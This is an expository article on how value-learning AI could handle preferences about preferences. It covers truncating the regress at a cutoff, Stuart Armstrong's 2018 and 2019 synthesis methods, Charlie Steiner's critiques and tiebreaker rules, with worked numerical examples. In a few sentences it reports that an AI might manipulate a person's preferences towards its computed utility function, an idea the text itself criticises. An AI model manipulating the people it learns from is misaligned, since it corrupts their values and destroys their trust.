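# Stopping at a chosen level of preferences about preferences when an AI learns human values

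## Preferences about preferences, and what it means to stop at a level

Value learning is a way of designing AI systems to infer what people value from evidence such as their choices, statements and reactions, rather than giving the systems a goal written in advance. Nate Soares gave the usual reason for this approach in a paper whose abstract appears in *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. A superintelligent machine will act as it was programmed to, but the formal goal its programmers wrote may fit their intentions badly, and learning from people ought to narrow that gap.

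People have preferences, and they also have preferences about their preferences. Someone who spends every evening watching videos may wish that she wanted to watch less. She may suspect that this wish is only guilt she picked up from her parents, and want it to influence her less. Then she may doubt that suspicion, because it gives her an excuse to keep watching. The series has no logical end, so a system that learns from her needs some way to decide how many levels to take into account. Designers who stop at an early level hope to avoid the mistakes people make when they reason over many levels about what they want, but stopping early may fix values that people have not thought through.

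### What choices and ratings leave open

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the closest thing to value learning in everyday use. People compare a language model's answers, and developers train the model towards the answers people prefer. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) places RLHF under the "preferentist" approach, a term from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), and lists three assumptions of that approach: that preferences represent human values adequately, that rationality means satisfying preferences as far as possible, and that fitting a model to preference data is a sound way to make it safe. Meta-preferences challenge the first assumption, because when a person disowns one of her own preferences, an accurate record of that preference misrepresents what she values.

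RLHF cannot tell such cases apart. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that RLHF treats all feedback the same way, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a passing taste.

An AI does no better by watching what people do. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, it tries to infer a person's reward function (a score for how good each outcome is to her) from her behaviour, assuming that she knows this function and wants to maximise it. The blog post *Learning (meta-)preferences* lists ordinary facts that do not fit this assumption. People procrastinate when they would generally prefer to get on with the task. They hold prejudices they do not want to hold. An addict may want to stay addicted, but if she had never started, she might have wanted never to become an addict. When what people do conflicts with what they say, the AI could reasonably take either as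 showing the true preference, and the design favours neither. The post proposes that the AI explicitly model people's meta-preferences and try to follow them. Behaviour then counts as a bias only if the person, at some level, regards it as one.

### Levels

An object-level preference, or level 0 preference, is about the world or one's own actions, such as wanting to watch videos, wanting a cigarette, or wanting poverty to end. A meta-preference is a preference about preferences. A level 1 preference is about level 0 preferences, and in general a preference at level k is about preferences at level k − 1. Philosophers start counting at one instead of zero, so their "second-order desire" is a level 1 preference.

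Harry Frankfurt made the idea famous in a 1971 essay. He observed that people may "want to have (or not to have) certain desires and motives" (quoted in Peeters, 2016, *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*). He called a narrower group of these wishes second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. The narrower notion is the useful one for a machine that acts on somebody's behalf. A doctor might be curious to feel what a craving is like without any wish to give in to it, and a system that took her curiosity as an instruction would have misunderstood her.

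Frankfurt (2005) later traced such attitudes to a division of consciousness in which we observe what is going on in our minds as if from a distance, and then approve or disapprove of it. *Higher-order preferences and the master rationality motive* (2008) describes the psychological counterpart, "mental decoupling", which lets someone represent her own desire as an object of thought. The paper also separates this ability from the motive to use it. This matters for value learning because a person may be able to criticise her desires but never do so, and a system that finds no meta-preference in her therefore cannot infer that she approves of what she wants.

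Everyday cases at level 1 are easy to find. *Conditional meta-preferences* mentions wanting to be more generous and wanting one's preferences to be more consistent. Many others are conditional. For example, I would want to accept a philosophical position if somebody gave me a very convincing argument for it, or to give up a cause if pursuing it led to disasters.

*Learning (meta-)preferences* gives an everyday example of a level 2 preference. Many people would endorse the principle that a choice between two options should not depend on another option they are not going to take. This is a level 1 preference, because it is about what their preferences should be like. But suppose cake is served after dinner, and you take the second-largest slice to avoid looking greedy. If the largest slice had already gone, yours would have been the largest left, and you would have taken a smaller one. Your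 choice therefore depends on a slice you were never going to eat, which breaks the principle. Most people would put manners ahead of the principle in this case, and that is a level 2 preference because it limits how far a level 1 preference should apply.

A preference's level depends on what the preference is about, not on how deep or important it is. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into four layers (short-term wants, instrumental goals, identity and abstract values) and connects higher-order preferences with the identity layer, where people hold commitments about which motives should govern them. These layers run from the momentary to the lasting, so they do not correspond to levels. A lifelong devotion to justice may be the most important thing about someone, but it is still an object-level preference because it is about the world.

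The other caution concerns what a meta-preference is. In *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, a short talk from June 2020, Charlie Steiner asked what we mean when we say that a smoker wants to quit. We might mean that she would take a pill that stopped her smoking, or that she has certain emotions and ways of talking. We could also mean that, if she were training a superhuman AI, she would try to change its code so that it did not count smoking among her real preferences. Steiner finds a shared pattern in these but no shared essence, and he treats meta-preferences as simply a subset of preferences. These meanings can conflict. A smoker who constantly talks of quitting might turn down the pill, and a designer who counts her talk will then record a different level 1 preference from one who counts her choices. Designers therefore have to interpret a person's attitudes to sort them into levels, even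 before deciding where to stop.

### The tower

Steiner (2020), in *Gricean communication and meta-preferences*, compares the series of levels to the layers in communication. Suppose you are driving towards me and I flash my headlights to get you to check yours. I expect you to ask yourself why I flashed, rather than react by reflex, so I have a model of you that contains your model of me. Steiner counts four layers in this act. We could in principle keep adding layers, but a few are enough in practice, and people stop there without noticing.

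Human values are inside humans, but not in a form that anyone could read off, so one can only point to them as elements of some model of humans. Steiner's answer is to use the model that humans think is best. But their view of which model is best is itself a preference, and to find it the system needs a model of humans as creatures with preferences about models of themselves. "And why stop there?" he asks, since people might also have preferences about the best way to model those preferences.

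In philosophy, Gary Watson described the same structure in a 1975 objection to Frankfurt, which Peeters recounts. If a person's desires need a higher desire to endorse them, it is hard to see why the higher one should not need endorsing too, and so on without end. This unending series, in which each level of preference is open to judgement by another, is the regress. Petersen's *Machines learning values* (2020) describes a closely related problem in machine learning, where judging one supposedly final value against another seems to require a further background standard.

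No physical system can fully represent an infinite series of preferences about preferences. But ignoring the higher levels would leave out part of what people care about. A smoker's wish to quit, for example, is often what she would most want a helpful machine to know.

A human brain is finite and can compute only so many levels of preferences about preferences, so the system could avoid an infinite regress by copying exactly those levels. But value learning would then become imitation of people, including every error they make in thinking about themselves. If imitation were the only goal, there would have been little reason to introduce meta-preferences.

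Steiner saw two other directions. One is to collapse the recursion by looking for a fixed point, a set of preferences that is acceptable by its own standards, so another level would change nothing. The other is to stop the recursion early, as speakers do, "without much loss in effectiveness". He was drawn to the second because in communication more recursive models are simpler, so by the fourth layer it may not matter that the first was crude.

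Steiner also saw where the analogy fails. The driver who flashes his lights holds every layer in his own head, and each deeper layer is a smaller model inside the one before it. Meta-preferences nest outward instead. The agent with the original preferences sits inside a larger agent with preferences about them, which sits inside a still larger one, and on this picture "the recursion explodes rather than converging". Stopping early loses little when each new level adds less than the last. Steiner hoped that values might work like that, but gave no argument that they do.

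### Truncation, stated exactly

To truncate the tower at level K, the designers first choose the whole number K, called the cutoff. The system then combines the person's preferences at levels 0 to K into one guide for action, a step called the synthesis. A preference's weight is the number that sets how much it counts in the synthesis. Wherever the synthesis would need a judgement from level K + 1 or higher, the system uses a default rule that the designers set beforehand.

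In symbols, write P₀ for the person's object-level preferences, P₁ for her preferences about those, and so on up, and let D be the default rule. The truncated guide for action is then

G(K, D) = S(P₀, P₁, …, P_K ; D)

where S is the synthesis. The notation has the merit of showing that a design has to specify two things, the cutoff and the default. It is tempting to think that a designer can choose K and say nothing about D. But a system that simply ignores everything above level K is following a default rule, namely to take the preferences at level K at face value. Training on raw choices and ratings is roughly the case K = 0 with that default, though only roughly, because a thoughtful rater may do some reflecting before she answers.

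*Learning (meta-)preferences*, for example, assumes preferences up to meta-meta-meta-preferences, "but no more", which sets K at 3, on the grounds that there may be problems of convergence. When levels conflict, it assumes that higher levels take precedence over all lower ones. Weights would be the natural choice, since a wish to avoid procrastinating is good until it starts to limit imagination too much, but the post says it is unclear how such weighting would work. A person might object to the precedence rule because she thinks she is worst at forming her highest-level preferences and that they should count for less. Her objection is a preference about how her level 3 preferences should count, so it belongs to level 4, above the cutoff, and the precedence rule applies without her input.

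Truncation is narrower than caution about higher levels. A design can be cautious while still including many levels, by treating the upper ones as small corrections to the object level that should shrink quickly as one goes up. A search for a fixed point also differs from truncation, because it ends at whatever level the preferences stop changing. A cutoff at level K truncates something only if the person has preferences above K, so a cutoff at level 2 leaves out nothing for someone whose preferences about herself stop at level 1.

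### Asking, combining and freezing

Discussions of "stopping at a level" tend to conflate three decisions that designers can make separately: which levels to ask people about, which levels to include in the synthesis, and whether to keep the result fixed over time.

Asking people about a level of their preferences is one way to gather evidence about it, but a system can also learn without asking, since conduct and especially speech reveal some meta-preferences unprompted. A system can also ask about a level and then give the answers no weight, perhaps using them only to check whether people are content with the outcome. There is some reason to ask sparingly, because the way a question is asked can change the answer. Kanwal and Tran review decades of research showing this effect. People look more favourably on a medical treatment described by its chance of survival than by its chance of death,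 although the probabilities are identical, and the preferences they express vary with whether researchers have them choose, rate or price the options. People presumably know their own minds fairly well about treatments and goods, so it would be surprising if questions about their attitudes to their own guilt gave steadier results. *Learning (meta-)preferences* adds the more pointed worry that an AI which picks the questions can influence which meta-preferences a person ends up endorsing.

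The cutoff K applies only to the synthesis. The number of reflective questions a designer asks people doesn't determine it. A system that asks only one may still infer a good deal about level 2 from its other data on those people, or it may disregard the answer altogether.

Whether a system freezes people's preferences depends on whether it keeps relearning them, not on its cutoff K. A system with K = 0 that relearns people's wants each morning freezes nothing. It follows those wants even when its own recommendations have changed them, which is the kind of influence Kanwal and Tran want alignment research to govern. Another system could admit ten levels of reflection, compute the answer once and pursue it for good, which would be lock-in despite the high cutoff. The scheme in *Learning (meta-)preferences* falls somewhere between these. To stop the AI from manipulating the preferences it is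 trying to learn, the post suggests using data the AI cannot influence, such as the person's behaviour over the last year, so that the system infers her past reward function instead of her current one. Whether this locks in her past preferences depends on whether anyone later updates the estimate.

Conditional meta-preferences show why the difference matters in practice. A person who would want to give up her cause if it led to disasters has a level 1 preference, which a modest cutoff K includes. If the system stores the condition, the preference can take effect when a disaster happens. But if it stores only that she supports the cause today, it loses her provision for changing her mind, and raising K would not prevent that.

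### An illustration: videos or study

In a hypothetical example, a student can spend a free evening watching videos or studying. Her object-level preference for watching videos has weight 5, and her preference for studying has weight 4.

At level 1 she feels guilty about how much she watches, and the guilt subtracts 3 from the weight of watching. At level 2 she distrusts the guilt because it seems to her a leftover of a strict upbringing, and this distrust cancels 80% of the deduction. At level 3 she distrusts her distrust because it looks like an excuse that someone who wanted to watch videos would find, so she halves the cancellation from 80% to 40%. The weight of studying stays at 4 throughout. The default rule, which is the simplest available, is to take the highest admitted level at face value.

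If she cancels a share c of the guilt, watching scores 5 − 3 × (1 − c) from level 1 upwards.

| Cutoff K | Share of guilt cancelled | Deduction | Watching | Studying | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 5 | 4 | watch |
| 1 | 0% | 3 | 2 | 4 | study |
| 2 | 80% | 0.6 | 4.4 | 4 | watch |
| 3 | 40% | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4 | study |

The student's attitudes are the same in every row, but the verdict changes each time the designers move the cutoff by one. In a case like this, whoever sets K is choosing between videos and study on her behalf, probably without knowing it.

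In this case, the score changes by less at each level (3, then 2.4, then 1.2), which is the well-behaved pattern that Steiner feared meta-preferences might not have. But shrinking corrections don't guarantee a settled verdict when the options are close. Any further level that cancels some share of the correction just below it can only bring the score to a point between the last two values, which after level 3 means between 3.2 and 4.4. Studying scores 4, which is inside that range, so a level 4 doubt that undid more than two-thirds of the halving would change the choice for the evening back to videos.

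The default rule matters as much as the cutoff. Suppose the designers apply the top level at half strength because nothing has checked it. With K = 2, the student's distrust cancels 40% of her guilt instead of 80%, the score for watching falls from 4.4 to 3.2, and she studies. She also studies with K = 1, where watching scores 3.5, and with K = 3, where it scores 3.8. Under this default, the verdict no longer depends on which of the three meta-levels the designers stop at, though her attitudes haven't changed.

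None of this is evidence about how real preferences behave. The alternation comes from the chosen numbers, and other numbers would remove it. If studying had weight 4.5, every cutoff from 1 upwards would favour studying, so a designer could stop at level 1 without changing the result. If it had weight 6, the student's opinions about her own guilt would make no difference. Real people's preferences may also be less definite than an 80% cancellation. Steiner suspects that the best humans can do is espouse mostly consistent general principles that do not determine any one preference exactly and "might change day to day". A student who distrusts her excuses on Monday may find them reasonable by Thursday, and the table does not account for such changes.

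## Stuart Armstrong's method for combining the levels

The formula G(K, D) leaves the synthesis S undefined. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has made the most detailed attempt to define it. He proposed one method in 2018 and a different one in a 2019 research agenda. Neither sets a number K, but each has to end the regress somewhere, and the two methods give the higher levels of preference very different amounts of influence.

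### Adequate, not elegant

In the 2018 post *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong wanted an AI to extract one consistent reward function from a single person's contradictory preferences. He thought earlier attempts had been too ambitious. Some covered every choice a person could face but ignored most of what people care about, as hedonic utilitarianism does by counting only pleasure and pain. Others examined a tiny part of the problem in great depth, and his example was the literature on the trolley problem. A partial answer can't guide an AI, and he compared the elegant complete answers to utopias, which don't suit real humans.

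Armstrong settled for a complete answer that was adequate. He considered an answer adequate if it did not lead to disaster, judged by the person's current values, and if any strong value or meta-value strongly influenced the result unless her other values pointed strongly the other way. This standard rules out a cutoff of K = 0, which would ignore even a smoker's strong wish to lose her craving.

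Aiming for adequacy also let Armstrong make arbitrary choices and plan to improve them later. When a reader complained that the reasons behind the formalism were hard to follow, he replied that not all his choices had deep philosophical justifications. He was relying on people's own meta-values to justify how the AI resolved their values.

### Weights and endorsements

The method uses statements that the person might agree to, such as "I like eating bacon" and "I want to keep slim". The AI estimates how much she accepts each statement, from 0 to 100, and how far it endorses or rejects each possible reward and each other statement, from −1 to 1. One of Armstrong's meta-values, "Short-term values are less important", rejects the liking for bacon at −1. Without meta-values, each reward counts in proportion to the weight of the statements that endorse it, and the AI looks for the best compromise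 between bacon and slimness.

Rejecting a value is different from wanting its opposite. Armstrong contrasts wanting to be thin, wanting to be fat, and not wanting to care about one's weight. A person who doesn't want to care would like slimness to count for less, perhaps for nothing, but she doesn't want to get fat. Her attitude can therefore reduce the value placed on slimness to zero, but can't make it negative.

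The weights are forecasts of the person's later opinions, so they include some reflection even before the AI consults any meta-value. Someone who has never thought about liposuction will oppose it if it is introduced with "lazy people can cheat by...", but favour it if the description starts with "efficient people can optimise by...". Armstrong's AI averages her later opinions over many possible futures, leaving out those in which she never considers the matter and those in which the AI steers her. The futures can include philosophical thought experiments and her reactions to them. Armstrong admits that the choice of futures is vitally important and that he has not settled it. He also warns that giving philosophy more weight makes the result more coherent but raises the risk of losing key parts of human values.

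A designer who deleted every meta-value from this method would therefore still let in a good deal of reflection.

### Averaging over every order

Meta-values can refer to one another in circles. Armstrong removes the simplest case by setting every value's endorsement of itself to zero, but a value can still affect itself through a second value that it endorses or rejects. To prevent this, he puts the values in order and goes through them once. The first value keeps its own weight. Each later value starts with its own weight, and the values before it raise or lower that weight, though never below zero. No circle can form because only earlier values can affect later ones. Since any single order would be arbitrary, the AI repeats the procedure for every possible order and averages the results.

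Armstrong's description comes to the following in symbols, if each endorsement counts in proportion to the adjusted weight of the value behind it. Write W(v) for the original weight of value v, θ(u, v) for how far u endorses v, and σ for an order:

W_σ(v) = max(0, W(v) + the sum of W_σ(u) × θ(u, v) over every u before v in σ)

The final weight of v is the average of W_σ(v) over all orders. This rule determines how much the higher levels count, as a small calculation shows, although Armstrong told readers who don't like mathematics to skip this part because "there is no real insight here". He did not state the numbers below or the general result drawn from them; they are calculated from his method.

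Let A be a woman's liking for gossip, with weight 0.6, and B her disapproval of gossip, with weight 0.5. B counts against A at −0.8. These two values can be taken in two orders. If A comes first, it stays at 0.6. If B comes first, A falls to 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. A's average weight over the two orders is 0.4.

Now add C, her dislike of her own priggishness, which has weight 0.5 and rejects B at −1.

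| Order | Adjusted weight of B | Adjusted weight of A |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0.6 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0.6 |
| B, A, C | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B, C, A | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.467 |

C rejects B completely, has as much weight as B, and is unopposed. With C included, A rises from 0.4 to about 0.467. This recovers only a third of what A had lost, although one might expect B to drop out and A to return to 0.6.

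The reason is a matter of counting. C can affect A only through B, so it makes a difference only when C comes before B and B comes before A, and that happens in one order out of six. B's direct effect on A needs only B before A, which holds in half of the orders. In general, an effect that passes down a chain of k links involves k + 1 values. Those values can stand in (k + 1)! relative orders, and the effect gets through in exactly one of them, so on average it counts for 1/(k + 1)! of its full strength. Other values elsewhere in the line don't alter that fraction. For A the sum is

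0.6 − (0.5 × 0.8)/2 + (0.5 × 1 × 0.8)/6 ≈ 0.467

A level 1 judgement about an object-level value therefore has a weight of 1/2, a level 2 judgement 1/6, a level 3 judgement 1/24 and a level 4 judgement 1/120. The method has no cutoff, but along any one chain the weights shrink so quickly that high levels barely count.

In the example of the student and her videos, her guilt has a weight of 3, her distrust of the guilt 2.4 and her doubt about the distrust 1.2, and each rejects the one below it at −1. These weights reproduce the corrections in the earlier illustration. Averaged over orders, watching scores 5 with no meta-preferences, 3.5 with the guilt, 3.9 with the distrust added and 3.85 with the doubt as well. Studying scores 4, so she studies at every cutoff from 1 upwards, whereas before, her choice changed with each cutoff. A fourth level that completely undid the third would change the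 score by only 0.01.

Armstrong's averaging imposes the fading that Steiner hoped to find along each chain, whatever the person's attitudes are. This helps a designer who wants a stable answer, but it can misrepresent the person. The student's distrust of her guilt counts for only a sixth, even though it may be her most carefully considered opinion about herself. Even the smoker's direct wish to lose her craving has half its force removed, because the craving comes first in half of the orders. This fits badly with Armstrong's own requirement that a strong meta-value should strongly influence the result.

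The fractions are exact only while no weight hits the floor. If C had weight 1, the sum without a floor would put A at 0.533, because C would push B below zero and B's rejection of A would turn into support for it. With the floor, A stays at 0.467. A person may also have many chains of opinion leading to the same value. If ten values at each level judged every value on the level below, A would have 10 chains of one link leading to it, 100 of two links and 1,000 of three. If every chain were equally strong and affected A in the same direction, their combined shares would be 5, about 17 and about 42, so the higher levels would at first matter more than the lower ones. Few people can have that many opinions about their own opinions, and for someone with one or two at each level, the higher levels do matter less.

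### When the person objects to the method

She may dislike all this averaging. Armstrong's final step lets her endorse or reject methods of resolution through her values, and the AI then combines the results of those methods in proportion to her support for them. But the AI measures that support with weights from the original method, so the designers' rule still determines how much her views about weighting count. Armstrong accepted this for the time being. He doubted that many people have strong intuitions about such things, and he suspected that anyone who did would mostly hold them for the sake of some object-level value.

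He also had trouble with values that refer to the outcome of the whole process. Some people want their ethics to be entirely total utilitarian, so that only the total amount of well-being counts, and would object if even 0.01% of their ethics were something else. Another person might want to agree with whatever reward function the AI computes for her. Suppose the AI forecasts that she is equally likely to end up giving some value a weight of 0 or 10, and so sets it at 5. She will then disagree with the AI in either future, which gives the AI a reason to manipulate her towards 5. The most familiar case is the person who rejects any answer from the AI because she won't be told what she wants. Armstrong was not sure how much this last case matters, since an objection that applies equally to every answer gives the AI no reason to prefer one of them.

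A reader commenting on *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* suggested separating the levels, so that values at level n could endorse or reject only those at level n − 1. Any number of levels would then give a unique answer, and the true answer would be the limit as the number grows. The reader noted that there might be no limit, because the answers could alternate between odd and even levels. Separating the levels prevents circular endorsements and rejections, but K must again be chosen whenever the answers don't converge.

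### The 2019 agenda

Armstrong's research agenda of June 2019 replaces the averaging with an order that runs from the top level down. It aims to construct a utility function for one person at one moment. Such a function assigns a score to every possible world. Armstrong put the chance that the approach would lead to a safe AI at 10% or more, and the chance that some of its ideas would help other methods at 95%. He chose a utility function mainly because it tends to stay stable when an AI modifies itself. Wei Dai had objected to that stability in comments on Armstrong's earlier post *A theory of human values*, arguing that such a scheme would lock in people's values too early.

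Armstrong's method starts with what he calls partial preferences. These exist inside a person's mental models and compare situations along a single dimension, as when somebody wishes she were rich instead of poor and imagines everything else unchanged. A person has very few of these in mind at any moment, so the AI has to work out what she would say if asked. But questioning her can give her preferences she didn't have before, especially during a long exchange.

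Armstrong therefore relies on one-step hypotheticals, which are questions that take the person only a short way from her present state of mind. The AI may ask her to imagine that she and her family are in space, but it may not give her a lengthy description that could sway her opinion. If a question sets off a long chain of reasoning, the AI must treat the answer as a composite of several preferences rather than a single clear one. The AI counts conditional meta-preferences only if their conditions can be met by short streams of data that are unlikely to manipulate her. Without that rule, a person's wish to believe any long theory that sounds convincing would get around the ban on long descriptions.

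The AI then groups similar preferences, extends each group to situations the person hasn't considered, and adds the groups together according to their weights. Armstrong expects direct contradictions to be rare, because some compromise is nearly always available. An altruist with murderous tendencies, for example, could combine charity work with aggressive online games.

Meta-preferences change the weights before the AI does this sum. The AI first combines the preferences at the highest level, uses the result to raise or lower the weights of those below, and repeats this at each level down to the object level. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's “Research Agenda v0.9”*, Steiner's 2019 response, describes this process as aggregation "from the top down", with an update to the procedure after each level.

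The agenda gives no numerical rule for the adjustments. Applying the 2018 rule in the single order C, B, A shows how the change of direction affects the gossip example.

| | A alone | A with B | A with B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all orders (2018) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.467 |
| From the top down (2019) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

C now cancels B completely before B can affect A, and A returns to 0.6. That matches the woman's view, because if she has disowned her disapproval of gossip, it shouldn't make her give up any gossip. But C now moves A by 0.4, six times as much as under averaging, so a mistake about C also distorts A six times as much. The student's verdict again depends on how many levels the AI includes, since working from the top down gives exactly the scores in the earlier table.

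Higher-level preferences don't automatically override lower-level ones, though. Armstrong notes that a vague desire to follow some formal standard of behaviour need not overrule a strong love for a particular person, whereas it would under the precedence rule in *Learning (meta-)preferences*.

Some meta-preferences concern the synthesis itself. A philosopher might want higher-order preferences, or simple ones, to get extra weight. The AI combines these meta-preferences by the standard method, even when they conflict with that method, and then uses the result to change how it combines everything else. Armstrong wanted a fixed starting method partly because preferences could otherwise affect their own weight. The wish for a simple moral system is itself simple, so it would reinforce itself. A wish for complex values is also simple, so it would undermine itself. For similar reasons, he allows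 the preference that simple preferences get extra weight, which affects how the AI builds the utility function, but excludes the preference that the finished function be simple.

### Where the agenda stops

The agenda sets no numerical cutoff, but several of its rules have a similar effect. The use of one-step hypotheticals, for example, limits the evidence by how long a person must think to form a preference, whatever its level. The AI can include a level 3 preference that a person can state straight away, but it leaves out a level 2 preference that she would form only after a week of argument. Most people would presumably need more than one step to reach the higher levels, so in practice this limit may exclude most higher-level preferences.

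Because the method bars self-reference, each meta-preference may refer only to preferences below it, so a finite set of preferences must have a highest member, which no other preference judges. Armstrong leaves out preferences about their own weight, such as the view that all simple meta-preferences should count for less, and lists them among the method's unsolved problems. In the notation used earlier, K is the highest level at which a person has a usable preference, so it can differ between people, and the default rule D is the standard method of synthesis. People who have reflected a great deal will get a more idealised utility function than others. A bigot whose meta-preferences do not count against his bigotry will get a bigoted one, although the method removes preferences that rest on factual mistakes.

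Above these levels, the designers apply their own preferences, which Armstrong calls global meta-preferences. One example is the fear of a world that looks wonderful to anyone inspecting it but is terrible to live in. Armstrong thinks such a fear loses its point when it becomes one more weighted item in the sum, so designers should use it when they choose the method or check the result. He suggests that a final judge with the power to reject the utility function may be a sensible precaution. The designers' preferences may differ from the subject's. Armstrong concedes that overriding hers may be inevitable, since most people have never thought deeply about how to synthesise preferences, but he wants designers to notice when they do it.

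The person who won't be told what she wants is still a problem. Armstrong suggests involving her in building the function, so that she is more willing to accept it. He also raises the possibility that the AI might subtly manipulate her preferences towards the function if the designers are confident that the function is safe. One commenter replied that people who found out would trust the AI less and rebel more. That objection seems right, and manipulation is also an odd suggestion in a scheme designed so carefully to keep the AI from influencing the answers it collects.

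### Can people be trusted about meta-reasoning?

Steiner liked the agenda more than most proposals for value learning, but he distrusted this part of it. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's “Research Agenda v0.9”* he wrote that "humans often say things about meta-reasoning that would be disastrous if implemented". If he didn't already trust an AI, extra steps of meta-reasoning would make him trust it less. He agreed that the scheme needs such steps, because it collects preferences through separate short questions and never builds an explicit model of the person that could make those preferences consistent. He thought this would work very well if people were reliable about the principles for combining their preferences, but he didn't think they were. In the comments he added that people sometimes say foolish things about remote situations to preserve their self-image, and may answer hard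 questions with unjustified certainty.

In his agenda, Armstrong looks for preferences in people's mental models and treats their statements as evidence only when they are likely to be telling the truth, so a principle that someone recites but never uses in their thinking should count for little. The weighting keeps a weakly held principle from overruling a strong attachment. He also relies on very general preferences, such as not wanting everyone to die, which should push the synthesis away from disasters that narrower preferences might otherwise produce.

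This last safeguard is weakest in the cases Steiner worries about most, because a preference about synthesis changes the weights before the AI adds anything up. If someone sincerely believes that only simple principles deserve much weight, and the AI acts on that belief, it may reduce the weight of the many particular attachments that would have led her to see the result as terrible. The strength of her belief doesn't help, because a preference's weight measures how much she cares, not how likely she is to be right.

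The agenda separates conviction from reliability in one place. It gives less weight to a person's preferences about extreme and unfamiliar situations, however certain she feels, because her concepts may not fit those situations. The same reasoning would apply to her opinions about how to combine her opinions, which is a very unfamiliar subject, but Armstrong doesn't extend the discount to them. The 2018 averaging did discount the higher levels, but only as a by-product of the counting, and it discounted a wise level 2 opinion as much as a foolish one.

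That leaves the fixed starting method and the designers' checks as the strongest answer to Steiner. They limit what a bad principle can do even if the person doesn't recognise that it's bad. But the designers are human too, and they have to get their own meta-reasoning right. Steiner would prefer the AI to build a model of the person and treat her preferences as objects within it. Large models and computing power would then do much of what Armstrong designs by hand.

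Armstrong has occasionally edited the agenda to link it to newer work. His condensed restatement, *Ultra-simplified research agenda*, mainly emphasises giving the AI a human theory of mind, and leaves people's meta-preferences for designers to deal with "somehow". By September 2022, when he was interviewed on episode *18* of the podcast AXRP, he was working on concept extrapolation, extending a concept sensibly to cases unlike those from which an AI learned it. In one example from the interview, a system that recognises hot dogs encounters a new combination of sausage and bread. The same problem had already come up in the agenda, which considers people who prefer "natural" products. The word "natural" may lose its meaning in a world with very different technology. Better extrapolation would help an AI apply the preference in that world, but the AI would still need a rule for how much the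 person's opinion of the preference should count.

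## Higher-order preferences as tiebreakers, small weights or corrections

A designer may share Steiner's distrust of people's meta-reasoning but still want the AI to count a smoker's wish to quit. There are simpler ways than Armstrong's to keep higher-order preferences while limiting their influence. The AI could use them only to break ties, give them a small weight, let them rule options out, or treat them as corrections that shrink from level to level. These rules can give quite different answers from the same preferences.

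Suppose the student from the earlier illustration now has three ways to spend her evening.

| Option | Object-level score | Meta-level score |
|---|---|---|
| A: study | 0 | 2 |
| B: watch a documentary | 0.6 | 1 |
| C: watch videos | 1.2 | 0 |

The object-level score measures how much she wants to do each thing, and the meta-level score measures how much she would like to want to do it. The two scores rank the things in opposite order.

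The meta-level column is based on the assumption that her level 1 preferences, which are about her wants, can be converted into points for options such as documentaries. For example, "I wish I wanted to study" becomes points for studying. That is reasonable here, but it would misrepresent Armstrong's example of the person who doesn't want to care about her weight, since no option deserves extra points for that preference.

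### Strict tiebreakers

Under a strict tiebreaker, the AI ranks options by their object-level scores and considers meta-preferences only when two scores are exactly equal. This is a possible design that nobody seems to have proposed for meta-preferences. Its advantage is safety, since the student's foolish meta-preferences can never make the AI choose an option she wants less.

The tiebreaker rule is safe mainly because it rarely applies. If the AI estimates finely graded scores from data, two scores will almost never be equal. If scores run from 0 to 10 and all values are equally likely, two unrelated scores would match about once in 10,000 comparisons when recorded to three decimal places, and about once in 11 when recorded as whole numbers. An engineer who chooses how to round the scores therefore also chooses how much people's views of themselves count.

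*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) tested a tiebreaker on a related problem. It used a 2020 survey in which 1,376 people advised a Dutch municipality on energy policy by dividing 100 points among six policy options, and could also write down their reasons. The researchers tried to work out from these answers how each person ranked five values, including cost-effectiveness, leadership and cooperation.

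One study scored each value by adding up the points a person gave to the policies relevant to that value, and used the person's written reasons only to break ties. For someone who gave the six options 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0 points, leadership and cooperation would be tied at 80. If her reasons mentioned cooperation but not leadership, cooperation would rank higher.

Ties were easy to produce in this survey. The researchers initially scored leadership and cooperation as relevant to all the same policies except a plan to become a major energy supplier, so the two values tied for everyone who gave that plan no points. But the tiebreaker barely changed the average ranking. When Liscio and colleagues let written reasons override choices, the rankings changed much more and agreed better with two human evaluators. The best combined method matched the evaluators 2.64 times as well as choices alone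 did.

That figure covers only the 122 comparisons on which the two evaluators agreed, out of the 269 that both judged. The evaluators had also read the participants' reasons, which may have favoured methods that relied on those reasons. And a reason for a choice explains why someone chose a policy, not whether she is glad to have wanted it, so it isn't a meta-preference. Still, the study suggests that a tiebreaker can leave most of the available evidence unused even when ties are fairly common.

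### Ties with a tolerance

The obvious repair is to count near ties as ties. This too is a possible design with no known advocate. The designer sets a tolerance, say 1. If the object-level scores of two options differ by more than the tolerance, the AI chooses the option with the higher score. Otherwise, it uses meta-preferences to choose between them.

Studying and the documentary differ by 0.6, which is within the tolerance, so the meta-level preference breaks the tie and studying wins. The documentary and the videos also differ by 0.6, and the documentary wins in the same way. But the videos and studying differ by 1.2, which is more than the tolerance, so the videos win and the preferences form a cycle.

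An AI with this cycle has no best option to recommend. If it compares two options and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins. Starting with A and B ends in C (videos), starting with B and C ends in A (studying), and starting with A and C ends in B (the documentary). Whoever sets the order of comparison therefore decides how the student spends the evening. An AI that paid a small fee for each improvement could also go round the cycle forever, paying at every step.

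In 1956, the psychologist Duncan Luce described this structure, in which people can't tell options apart when they differ by less than some margin. Suppose one helping of rice is larger than another by the smallest difference a person can notice, and a third is halfway between them in size. The person prefers the largest to the smallest, but is indifferent between the middle one and either of the others. Luce called this kind of ordering a semiorder. A semiorder never produces a cycle by itself, because every preference is for the option with the higher score. But it leaves some pairs undecided, and cycles become possible when another criterion decides them.

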